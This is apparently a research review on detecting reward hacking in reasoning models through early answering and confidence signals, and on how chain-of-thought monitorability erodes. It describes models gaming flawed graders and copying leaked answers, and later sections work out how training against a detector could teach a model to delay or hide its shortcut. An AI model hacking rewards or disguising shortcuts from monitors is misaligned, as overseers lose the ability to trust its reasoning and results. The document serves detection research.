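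Their own results show that much of the text was unnecessary, even on GPQA Diamond, where the model seemed to need its reasoning. They saved as much as 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with little change in accuracy, by stopping when the probe's confidence was high enough. At other thresholds, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA Diamond.

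*TERMINATOR*, a method from Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), stops a model soon after it first reaches its final answer in the text. They used another model to find that point in finished chains of thought, then trained a classifier to recognise it from the hidden states. Stopping early shortened the chains by 14% to 55% on average across four sets of mathematics, science and coding problems.

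In an average over 3,200 chains, the model's confidence in its next token shifted sharply at that point, but the shift was hard to see in any single chain. Some words also changed in frequency, with "hmm" more common before the answer and "another" more common after it. The text after the answer often consisted of checks and alternative solutions. In such a chain, the model commits to its answer before the end but after writing out the work, so the text can still be a faithful record of how it reached the answer.

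Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, made the most extensive measurements. They collected 16 chains for each question from six reasoning models, cut every chain at many points, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. If $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after step $k$, $L(k)$ is the number of tokens so far, $n$ is the last step, and $k^*$ is the earliest step with the highest accuracy, their two measures are

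$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{accuracy lost} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

| Test | Tokens after peak accuracy | Accuracy lost by the end, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 |

On MATH-500, most of the text came after the peak but barely lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, continuing appeared to lower accuracy more. On all the tests, the later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, as one would expect if the models had usually finished by then.

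Both measures probably overstate the problem, because Guan and colleagues chose the peak in hindsight from noisy samples. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is 50% at each of 33 points along a chain, and a researcher samples 16 answers at each point. By luck alone, the best of the 33 scores will be about 75% on average. The model would appear to lose about 25 percentage points by the end, although its true accuracy never changed. The effect is small when nearly every answer is right, which may partly explain the contrast between MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

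The overthinking ratio also counts questions that a model never solves. If every sampled answer is wrong, accuracy stays at zero, so it is at its maximum before the first step and the whole chain counts as overthinking.

Text that comes after a model has committed to an answer isn't necessarily wasted. A check that finds no error looks redundant afterwards, but the same kind of check led DeepSeek-R1 to correct its answer about Python 3. If a model commits halfway through a chain, it helps to look at whether the first half contains the work needed to reach the answer. If the answer can be read before the first sentence, the text can't show whether the model took a shortcut, because a recalled fact, a quick judgement and a letter copied from a hint would all be readable at that point.

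## Can early commitment expose an answer taken from a hint or a loophole?

Nobody can be sure why a model had its answer early on an ordinary question. Several research groups have therefore planted shortcuts, so they could check each suspicious response against a known cause. Most of them study reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. Their detectors test for answers that come early in the written chain of thought, rather than in the model's early layers.

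### TRACE: how soon would the answer earn the reward?

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues turned early answering into a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). Lanham and colleagues had used early answering to measure how much a model relies on its reasoning in general. TRACE gives each response its own score, and it counts an early answer if that answer would earn the reward, even if it differs from the final one. The difference matters when a faulty grader accepts many wrong answers. The procedure has five steps:

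1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its chain of thought at several points.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Average the reward. In maths, this is the share of five sampled answers that the grader accepts. In code, it is the share of tests that one program passes, or 1 if the program exploits the loophole.
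4. Plot the average reward against the share of the text kept, and take the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

If $\bar{R}(x)$ is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction $x$ of its reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar{R}(x)\,dx$$

Two invented responses show how it works:

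| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, copied answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Reward, worked-out answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |

Each quarter of the text contributes the average of the rewards at its two ends, so the first score is (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.95. Both responses end with full reward, so a grader that saw only the final answers could not tell them apart. If the model's average score before training was 0.4, TRACE would flag only the copied answer.

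The threshold rests on the assumption that, before training, the model earns rewards mainly on easy problems, so its average score reflects the effort it normally needs for easy work. If a model needs even less of its reasoning on harder problems, it is probably getting the reward some other way.

### Four planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues built two kinds of loophole into two kinds of task:

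| Task | Answer in the prompt | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer comes before the question and looks like a problem number | Any negative number earns full reward |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct program and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it if it does | Any program containing the word "else" earns full reward |

The researchers trained small open models until each one earned more reward than a copy trained without the loophole. They asked one of these models to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube, and put the answer, 24, before the question. Its reasoning first reached a wrong number and then seemed to correct itself to 24, but the model could already give 24 when the researchers cut the reasoning short. In the flawed-grader condition, a model reasoned to 22 and then submitted −22. Its answers were already negative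 when the researchers cut its reasoning off early and forced it to answer, although the full reasoning would look ordinary to a reader, with a slip at the end.

To compare detectors, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of shortcuts that the detector catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One test of TRACE used a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with answers in its prompts, and compared prompts with and without the answer. In maths, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, against about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. In code, TRACE scored 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor of the same kind scored below 0.1. TRACE's maths score also rose above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training data had the leaked-answer loophole, or half had the flawed-grader loophole.

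The F1 of 0.6 in code is hard to interpret by itself, because a detector that flags every response would have an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half of the responses are shortcuts.

The maths result has a different weakness. The honest group included responses to prompts that did not contain the answer, so TRACE could do well partly by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt. A model forced to answer at the very start can only use the hint or guess, so it might copy the hint then but still do the work when it has room to write. In another experiment, which partly answers this objection, Wang and colleagues gave the same hinted prompts to a model trained with hints and one trained without them. The model trained without hints generally earned the reward only once its reasoning had reached the answer, so a hint in the prompt does not produce a high score in every model.

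Text monitors did better when the loophole took some work to exploit. If the hint was a calculation instead of a number, the model had to write the calculation out, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect the shortcut. Early answering and text monitoring may therefore suit different shortcuts. Text monitors did worse on larger models, which wrote more convincing reasoning.

TRACE scored lower in a later study that shares one of its developers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models partway through training, when they exploited the loophole on only some questions. TRACE's F1 was about 60% on code and on multiple-choice logic problems, and at most 53% early in maths training. The study's own method sorts responses into two clusters according to the changes to the model's weights that would make each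 response more likely. It scored around 80% on code and logic, but someone first has to inspect 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the responses that exploit the loophole. The early stages matter most in practice, because developers can still intervene before the model has stopped trying to solve the problems.

### Finding a loophole without knowing what it is

A detector would be more useful if it could lead developers to a flaw they had not noticed. Wang and colleagues tested this on the maths model that had leaked answers in only some of its data. They sorted its responses into two clusters using only the TRACE score, then gave another language model samples from both and asked how they differed. The second model correctly identified the number in front of the question, but could not do so when the clusters were based on the text monitor's verdicts.

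The experiment shows that the scores can separate the two kinds of data, but the researchers helped the second model by telling it in the prompt that cheating cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". A developer who didn't know what the loophole was could not supply that clue.

The researchers also acknowledge that they did not systematically study models that exploit a hint without being trained to. If the model already copies hints before training, its average score is too high and the threshold will miss later cases. They suggest setting the threshold on a small set of known clean questions, which would also help with overthinking. One model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut. They also expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a model to evade the test.

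### Commitment without a reward

TRACE needs a grader for every early answer. Developers have one during reinforcement learning, but usually not once people are using the model. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, replaced the reward with the model's own final answer, $A$. They cut the chain every 30 tokens, sampled five forced answers at each cut, and calculated the share that matched:

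$$c(t) = \Pr[\text{forced answer after } t \text{ tokens} = A]$$

Their main measure is the share of the text the model needs before at least four of the five answers match. Unlike the commitment point defined earlier, it does not require the answers to keep matching afterwards.

The researchers gave a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B the first 50 questions in the GSM8K test set, once unchanged and once with a line giving the correct answer. The model committed to an answer after a median of 72.7% of the response text without the hint and 3.2% with it. It committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. The commitment point separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC rose to 0.931 when the researchers kept only the 40 pairs in which both answers were correct, so the measure was not just detecting wrong answers.

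The researchers originally expected honest reasoning to show reversals, with the model losing confidence in an answer and then recovering it, but a measure of such reversals scored only 0.520. The measure that worked could not always separate the two conditions. On easy problems, the model sometimes committed early in both. In four cases it got the answer wrong despite the hint, and those responses looked like honest reasoning, with a median commitment at the very end.

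The study shows that a hint makes the answer available early, but not that the model relied on the hint. Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt whenever they forced an answer, and they labeled responses by which prompt the model saw, not by how it reached its answer. The model also solved 40 of the 50 problems without help, so it did not need the hint for most of them. Shen and colleagues describe early commitment as a way to choose responses for closer inspection, not as proof of hacking.

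### When confidence rises too early

The most direct test of the question came in September 2026. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang and colleagues looked for early commitment without a grader and without sampling any answers. After each step of the reasoning they add the markers that open the answer, then read the model's probabilities for the next token. With $p_i$ as the probability of token $i$, their confidence score is the negative of the entropy:

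$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A model that splits its probability evenly among four tokens scores −1.39, and one that gives 97% to a single token and 1% to each of three others scores −0.17. The procedure, called ConfLens, uses the area under this curve over the whole chain as its detection score.

They tested it in three settings, with maths problems and with questions about what a short program does. In the explicit setting, the prompt gives the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the implicit setting, the answer appears without explanation, and reinforcement learning has taught the model to use it. The third setting uses a biased grader, which also accepts any multiple of 5 in maths and any answer containing a "2" in code. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, one of three small models. The text monitor was GPT-4o.

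| Task and shortcut | Text monitor, F1 | TRACE, F1 | ConfLens, F1 | TRACE, AUROC | ConfLens, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Maths, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Maths, biased grader | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.928 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.774 |
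| Code, biased grader | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

Early confidence detects shortcuts well in maths when the model has learned to take them in training. It does much worse when there is an explicit hint, and in code it is then only slightly better than chance. Both detectors were also weaker early in training, when the models had begun to use the shortcut but did not yet depend on it.

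ConfLens is more practical than TRACE because it took between a tenth and a twentieth of the time, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. On maths problems with implicit hints, TRACE had the higher AUROC in all three models. The table's maths figures for TRACE also match, to three decimals, those that Zhang and colleagues report for self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one. Two different measures are unlikely to match this closely in all three settings, so the comparison with TRACE needs care.

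The method's weakness on code probably comes from reading a single token. Zhang and colleagues point out that answers to code questions are longer. A list, for example, begins with a bracket, and the model can predict the bracket with certainty without having computed anything that follows it.

They also asked the models to judge, at each step, whether the reasoning so far would lead to an accepted answer. In maths with an explicit hint, the models rated shortcut responses lower than honest ones, and the detection score was 0.283, well below chance. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as models hiding their confidence. But the low ratings may simply have been accurate, because the question told the models to check whether the partial reasoning was sound, and reasoning written to fit a copied answer often isn't.

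How the responses were labelled makes the main result more convincing in one respect. In the two hint settings, the shortcuts are responses to problems that the model gets wrong without the hint, so they come from the harder problems. Difficulty alone would make the model commit later on these problems, but it committed earlier.

The labels are still imperfect. In one example, a model was told that 70 of 93 pupils take maths and 54 take a language, and had to find how many take only maths. When the prompt included the answer, 39, the model worked through the problem correctly. When the prompt left it out, the model calculated 39 again, but then wrote that 28 would be a better fit "based on typical problem constraints and options" and answered 28. The test labels the first response a shortcut, although the model did the same valid calculation both times.

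ConfLens also needs labelled examples. To turn its scores into verdicts, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of labelled responses, and someone has to know some of the shortcuts to label those responses. They also note that they tested only tasks with checkable answers and did not calibrate the entropy to correspond to a probability of being right.

### What a chain looks like when the model has seen the answer

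All of these detectors force answers. Searching the reasoning text for the answer would take less compute. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how often a model writes the answer early when given it beforehand. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems normally, then gave it each correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They kept only chains that ended correctly. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of the normal chains and 47.4% of the chains written with the answer supplied.

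The groups differ clearly, but the measure is a poor test of a single chain. It would miss more than half of the chains written towards a known answer and wrongly flag more than a quarter of the normal ones. Even with equal numbers of each, only 64% of its flags would be right. The effect also varied across eight models, from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 26.6 points.

Whether the answer appeared early depended heavily on the problem. Lee and colleagues found that, on problems where the model stated a known answer early, 48.9% of the normal chains also contained the answer in their first fifth, compared with 6.0% on the remaining problems. Some of this may be coincidence, since an answer such as 2 is likely to turn up early in almost any calculation.

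A model may also state its answer early because of how it learned to write, even when the current prompt offers no shortcut. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the normal chains and another on the chains written towards a known answer. On new problems with no answer in the prompt, the second copy stated its final answer early in 48.7% of chains, against 36.5% for the first. It was also much less accurate, at 78.9% against 95.1%. Most of this loss in accuracy came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the chains were written with the answer visible but with neutral instructions, the loss was about one percentage point.

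### Early answers without shortcuts, and shortcuts without early answers

Easy questions, memorised items and multiple choice all produce early commitment without a hint or loophole. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 41% of its MMLU responses, although the questions contained no planted hints.

On ordinary questions, a stable answer may even be a sign of faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) measured how much the distribution of forced answers changed from one step to the next in 633 responses that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. The distribution changed more in the unfaithful responses, the opposite of what we would expect if unfaithful reasoning goes with an answer fixed in advance. A detector that treated smaller changes as a sign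 of unfaithfulness scored 0.374, worse than chance.

Angdembay and colleagues found a similar reversal when they removed single steps from the reasoning. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can find the answer again when part of its text is missing, while one that has written a justification may depend on the exact wording. Their labels differ from those in the planted-hint experiments, because human annotators judged whether the reasoning was faithful, not whether the model had copied something. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a detector that works on hinted maths problems will work in general use.

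About 69% of the unfaithful responses had wrong answers, so treating every wrong answer as unfaithful identified unfaithful reasoning with a score of 0.696, better than any of the measures based on changing or analysing the steps. Among wrong answers, none of those measures did detectably better than chance. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.679 on the wrong answers and 0.830 on the right ones.

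Shortcuts can also take effect late. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and the reasoning never mentioned it. They replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. Where the answer changed, the hint alone was not enough, and its influence had passed at least partly through the text. *Thought Branches* raises a related possibility, that a hint acts as "a subtle bias that accumulates mostly silently". A detector that looks for an answer at the start would miss that kind of influence.

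Early answering can miss a shortcut that takes a long time to carry out. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that gives the 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model estimated that they lie near 200,162, then tested nearby numbers until a set multiplied to the given product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the model could not have the answer until the search had finished, so early answering would show nothing unusual.

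### How many flags would be right?

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 1% of responses take a shortcut, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 responses there are 100 shortcuts, of which it flags 90. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest responses. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = \frac{90}{1{,}080} \approx 8\%$$

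For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9%.

Real shortcut rates vary widely. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of responses to common maths problems, 28.3% for olympiad problems and 37.4% for HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. These are probably underestimates, because their automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts confirmed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents. With their native agent software, GPT-5.4 took them in 50.9% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%. The table applies the same hypothetical detector to some of these rates.

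| Setting | Responses that take a shortcut | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 1% | 8% |
| Common maths problems | 2.2% | 17% |
| Olympiad problems | 28.3% | 78% |
| HLE | 37.4% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 with planted shortcuts | 50.9% | 90% |

The last column is optimistic, because the detector would not catch 90% of slow shortcuts such as the search for primes. The false alarm rate won't stay at 10% everywhere either. If the detector flagged every confident start on MMLU, it could wrongly flag as many as 41% of honest responses, and at a 1% shortcut rate only about 2% of its flags would be right. An F1 score from a test with many planted shortcuts doesn't show how few flags would be right when shortcuts are rare.

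### Matched prompts and difficulty baselines

It is fairer to compare a model's scores on the same question with and without the suspected cue. Suppose a model has a TRACE score of 0.95 on the leaked version of the stone question and 0.30 on the plain version. The difference of 0.65 can't come from the difficulty of the physics, which is the same in both. If the model instead remembers the answer, it might score 0.95 on both versions, a difference of zero. Shen and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration, and their paired design is the main strength of their small study.

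Removing these innocent cases would make the detector's flags much more reliable. Suppose 1% of answers are shortcuts and the detector catches 90% of them. If matched prompts cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about 48% of flagged answers would be shortcuts, up from 8%.

Anyone who can remove a cue from a prompt can also change it to point to a wrong answer, which tests the model's reliance on the cue more directly than timing does. Matched prompts, with and without the cue, are therefore most useful for checking how well an early-commitment detector works.

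A developer could set a difficulty baseline for each question without knowing the cue, by measuring how often the model succeeds without writing any reasoning, or how soon an earlier version of the model commits. Early commitment would be suspicious if the earlier version almost never solved the question, but would mean little if it always did. TRACE uses a single average for all questions, so a baseline for each one would be a natural improvement. It still wouldn't distinguish shortcuts from honest learning, because a model that has mastered a type of problem, or memorised the item, will also commit sooner than it used to. A flag would therefore be a reason to look at the prompt and the grader.

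### Has anyone tried the same test with layer depth?

Nobody appears to have tested settling depth on these planted loopholes. Wang and colleagues mention the deep-thinking ratio as another possible measure of effort and say they would like to see whether such measures can detect reward hacking. Chen and colleagues compared the ratio with accuracy, not with the use of hints.

Some studies have read hidden states in similar experiments without measuring when an answer settles. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to follow words related to a hint through the layers and describe how the hint's influence spreads. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to identify which option a hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma models, even when the model had not followed the hint. Wang, Pham and colleagues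 came closest to a direct comparison. On the maths task with leaked answers, they grouped responses by their hidden states in five layers and trained a classifier on those states. Both methods detected some of the cheating but were less accurate than gradients at most stages of training.

Settling depth measured at the end of a chain of thought may not distinguish worked-out answers from copied ones, because by then an honest model may only be repeating an answer it has already written down. A better test would cut the chain of thought at several points, force an answer at each, as TRACE does, and record that answer's settling depth on matched prompts with and without the hint.

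## Would these signals survive training that changes or targets them?

A baseline for how early answers normally settle, measured on one version of a model, may be wrong for the next version. Ordinary training can shift the signals by accident, and efficiency training shifts them deliberately because an answer that settles sooner takes less compute to produce. Training against a detector is the hardest case, because developers penalise the responses it flags and so reward any behaviour it misses.

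### Better models need less text

Some change has already happened by accident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. The researchers found that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The highest figure for any earlier model was about 6 minutes.

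*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where its success rate drops to half. A fit to the real short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The fit gave about 19 minutes only after the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, each with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

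The raw accuracy figures don't depend on that assumption:

| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Multi-step lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra also received a new system prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, so the prompt may account for some of the gain.

The GPQA Diamond result is a problem for early answering. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to need its reasoning on those questions, while Astra answers most of them correctly before writing anything. If an honest model's forced answers earned an average reward of 0.89 at the start of the chain, rising steadily to 1 by the end, its average TRACE score would be about 0.95. A copied answer can't score above 1, so it could exceed the honest average by only about 0.05. Harder questions would widen that gap somewhat, but only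 if the model couldn't answer them without written reasoning.

Text can also help a model even when it is unrelated to the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens gave it more positions at which to compute. So even if forced answers improve as a chain gets longer, that doesn't prove the model is using the chain's content. A useful control would be to replace the kept part of the chain with the same number of counting tokens.

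OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the trend to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Models that predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity, reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

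The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. Pretraining works by improving a model's predictions of text, so developers can't easily avoid this pressure while making better models.

These results concern reasoning text, and settling depth may change in the opposite direction. A model that does more of a calculation in one forward pass could reach its answer earlier in the text but at a later layer.

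### Training layers to agree sooner

Early-exit training is a more direct cause of shifted depth. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction, while early-exit training also scores earlier ones. If $y$ is the correct next token and $w_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$, the loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\ell w_\ell \log p_\ell(y)$$

Giving an earlier layer any weight in the training loss rewards the model for predicting the right token at that layer. LayerSkip, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, applied this idea to Llama models. It also skipped layers at random during training, later ones more often, so that the model would rely less on the later layers.

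All the layers in LayerSkip share one output layer, which the logit lens also uses. After this training, the lens may show an answer at an earlier layer, either because the model computes the answer earlier or because it computes the answer in the same layer as before but now stores it in a form the output layer can read. A fall in settling depth would not show which had happened.

A newer method works on looped models, which reuse their layers. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to a question and gives each an "advantage", which is positive if its reward $r_i$ is above the group's average:

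$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely, but applies this only to the prediction from the last loop. The new method, RLTT, applies it to every loop. If $P^{(t)}(y_j)$ is the probability that loop $t$ gives to token $y_j$, the main term for one response changes from

$$\hat{A} \sum_j \log P^{(T)}(y_j) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \hat{A} \sum_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log P^{(t)}(y_j)$$

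where $T$ is the number of loops and the weights $\omega_t$ add up to 1. (Both versions also divide by the length of the response.)

Suppose that four loops give the token C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and that each loop has a weight of 0.25. Raising the first loop's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.173 to the inner sum, while raising the last loop's from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.026. The objective therefore gains over six times as much from the first change, whereas GRPO's objective does not directly account for the first loop. Williams and Tureci write that equal weights encourage the model to form the right prediction as early as possible and keep it. In their main experiments, however, they weighted each loop by the exit gate's probability of stopping there, so loops where the gate rarely stops had less influence.

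Ouro-2.6B scored 86.0% on MATH-500 after training with RLTT, compared with 79.0% after GRPO. It solved ten of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with RLTT and five with GRPO. Its responses also became much shorter with RLTT than with GRPO, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Williams and Tureci attribute this to faster convergence inside the model. Their training curves track reward, response length and the certainty of the last loop's predictions. These curves fit the explanation but don't test it directly, because they don't show the loop at which a prediction settles.

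If the explanation is right, this kind of training could remove the contrast that a detector depends on. The training rewards a correct answer equally whether the model worked it out or copied it, so it pushes the tokens of both kinds of answer towards earlier loops.

Looped models have also moved beyond research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token to reach answers in fewer tokens. In such a model, "layer 20" could refer to any of three passes, so a settling depth must specify both the layer and the pass. Moving work from the text into the loops also makes answers available at earlier token positions, whether or not the model takes shortcuts.

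### The same answers at a different depth

A model's deep-thinking ratio can change even when its outputs do not. Suppose someone adds 12 layers to the end of GPT-OSS-120B, and these layers add nothing to the residual stream. Every output stays exactly the same, but the model now has 48 layers, and the ratio counts only tokens that settle at layer 41 or later. Every token still settles by layer 36, so every response has a ratio of zero, including the one that scored 19.0% before the change.

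Trained models can reach similar accuracy at different depths, even when no one has added useless layers. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Zhang (2026) changed how looped models choose a token without changing their weights. The method, LoopCD, guides the choice using the difference between the final prediction and one from an earlier loop. With half the usual number of loops, the models matched or exceeded the accuracy they had with all their loops and the ordinary way of choosing tokens. This doesn't show that the outputs were identical, since the models may have got different questions right.

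LoopCD also complicates the definition of settling. The settling rules assume that the model chooses its token from the final prediction. Under LoopCD, the model can choose a token that the last loop didn't rank first, so the prediction could settle on a token that never appears in the text.

Two models with the same test scores can therefore have different normal depths, and a developer who checks only the scores after an efficiency update won't notice that the baseline has changed.

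### Where does a length penalty move the commitment point?

Developers can also save computation by penalising long responses. The effect on the commitment point depends on which text the model learns to leave out. The next table shows a hypothetical honest solution before and after two kinds of shortening. In this example, forced answers earn no reward before the commitment point and full reward after it, so the TRACE score is one minus the commitment point.

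| Response | Tokens before commitment | Total tokens | Commitment point | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Fewer checks at the end | 400 | 500 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Shorter working at the start | 100 | 700 | 14% | 0.86 |

Removing the checks makes the model seem to commit to its answer later, although it still needs 400 tokens to reach it. Shortening the working makes the model seem to commit earlier, as it would if it took a shortcut.

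A length penalty can also hide copying. Suppose a model copies an answer after 20 tokens and then writes another 980. Its TRACE score is 0.98. If the penalty cuts the response to 50 tokens, the score drops to 0.60, the same as for the original honest solution. Reporting the number of tokens before commitment as well as the percentage would reveal that the model still copies the answer at token 20.

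Shorter chains of thought may also be harder to monitor by reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), one test model had become less monitorable because training had compressed its chain of thought. A length penalty could therefore weaken both text monitoring and early answering, though the effect on early answering depends on what the model cuts.

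### Penalising the score

Training against a detector differs from these cases because the model is rewarded for avoiding detection. Wang and colleagues considered penalizing high TRACE scores during reinforcement learning. They expect that a model would learn to keep its score low while still exploiting the loophole, so that the shortcut appeared only once the chain of thought was complete. They base this on earlier research in which models learned to hide their intentions when the reward included a text monitor's verdict. They left testing this on TRACE to future work.

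A small calculation shows why the expectation is reasonable. Suppose that a model can solve a task honestly, take a shortcut openly, or take the shortcut but delay any sign of the answer. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the TRACE score, the payoffs are:

| Behaviour | Reward | TRACE score | Payoff | Payoff at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.4 | 0.3 | $0.4 - 0.3\lambda$ | 0.10 |
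| Open shortcut | 1.0 | 0.95 | $1 - 0.95\lambda$ | 0.05 |
| Delayed shortcut | 1.0 | 0.3 | $1 - 0.3\lambda$ | 0.70 |

The delayed shortcut always receives 0.6 more reward than the honest solution, and for every positive $\lambda$ it receives more than the open shortcut. A developer who considered only honest solutions and open shortcuts would conclude that the penalty works, because the honest solution receives more reward than the open shortcut once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.92.

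A model can learn the delayed shortcut only if it sometimes produces it. If the penalty is in place from the start, the model might learn to solve the task before it ever finds the delayed version. A model that waits may also fail to copy the answer correctly. If this lowers the average reward from 1.0 to 0.9, delay beats the open shortcut only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.15, so a very weak penalty would not favour hiding the shortcut.

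But the model doesn't need to discover a complete disguise at once. Suppose that every response GRPO samples for a question takes the shortcut and earns full reward. The responses then differ only in their TRACE scores $s_i$, and the advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = -\frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the penalty's size, so however small $\lambda$ is, training favours shortcuts that become detectable slightly later than the rest. This can repeat at each step. Reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the standard deviation would favour the same shortcuts, but more weakly when $\lambda$ is small.

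Training could lower the score in two ways. On the leaked version of the stone question, the model might read the tag at once but learn to give a wrong letter whenever someone cuts its reasoning short. A probe might still detect the hidden letter. Or the model might write a page of physics and look up the tag only at the end. There would then be no early answer to find, although the final answer would depend on the tag just as much.

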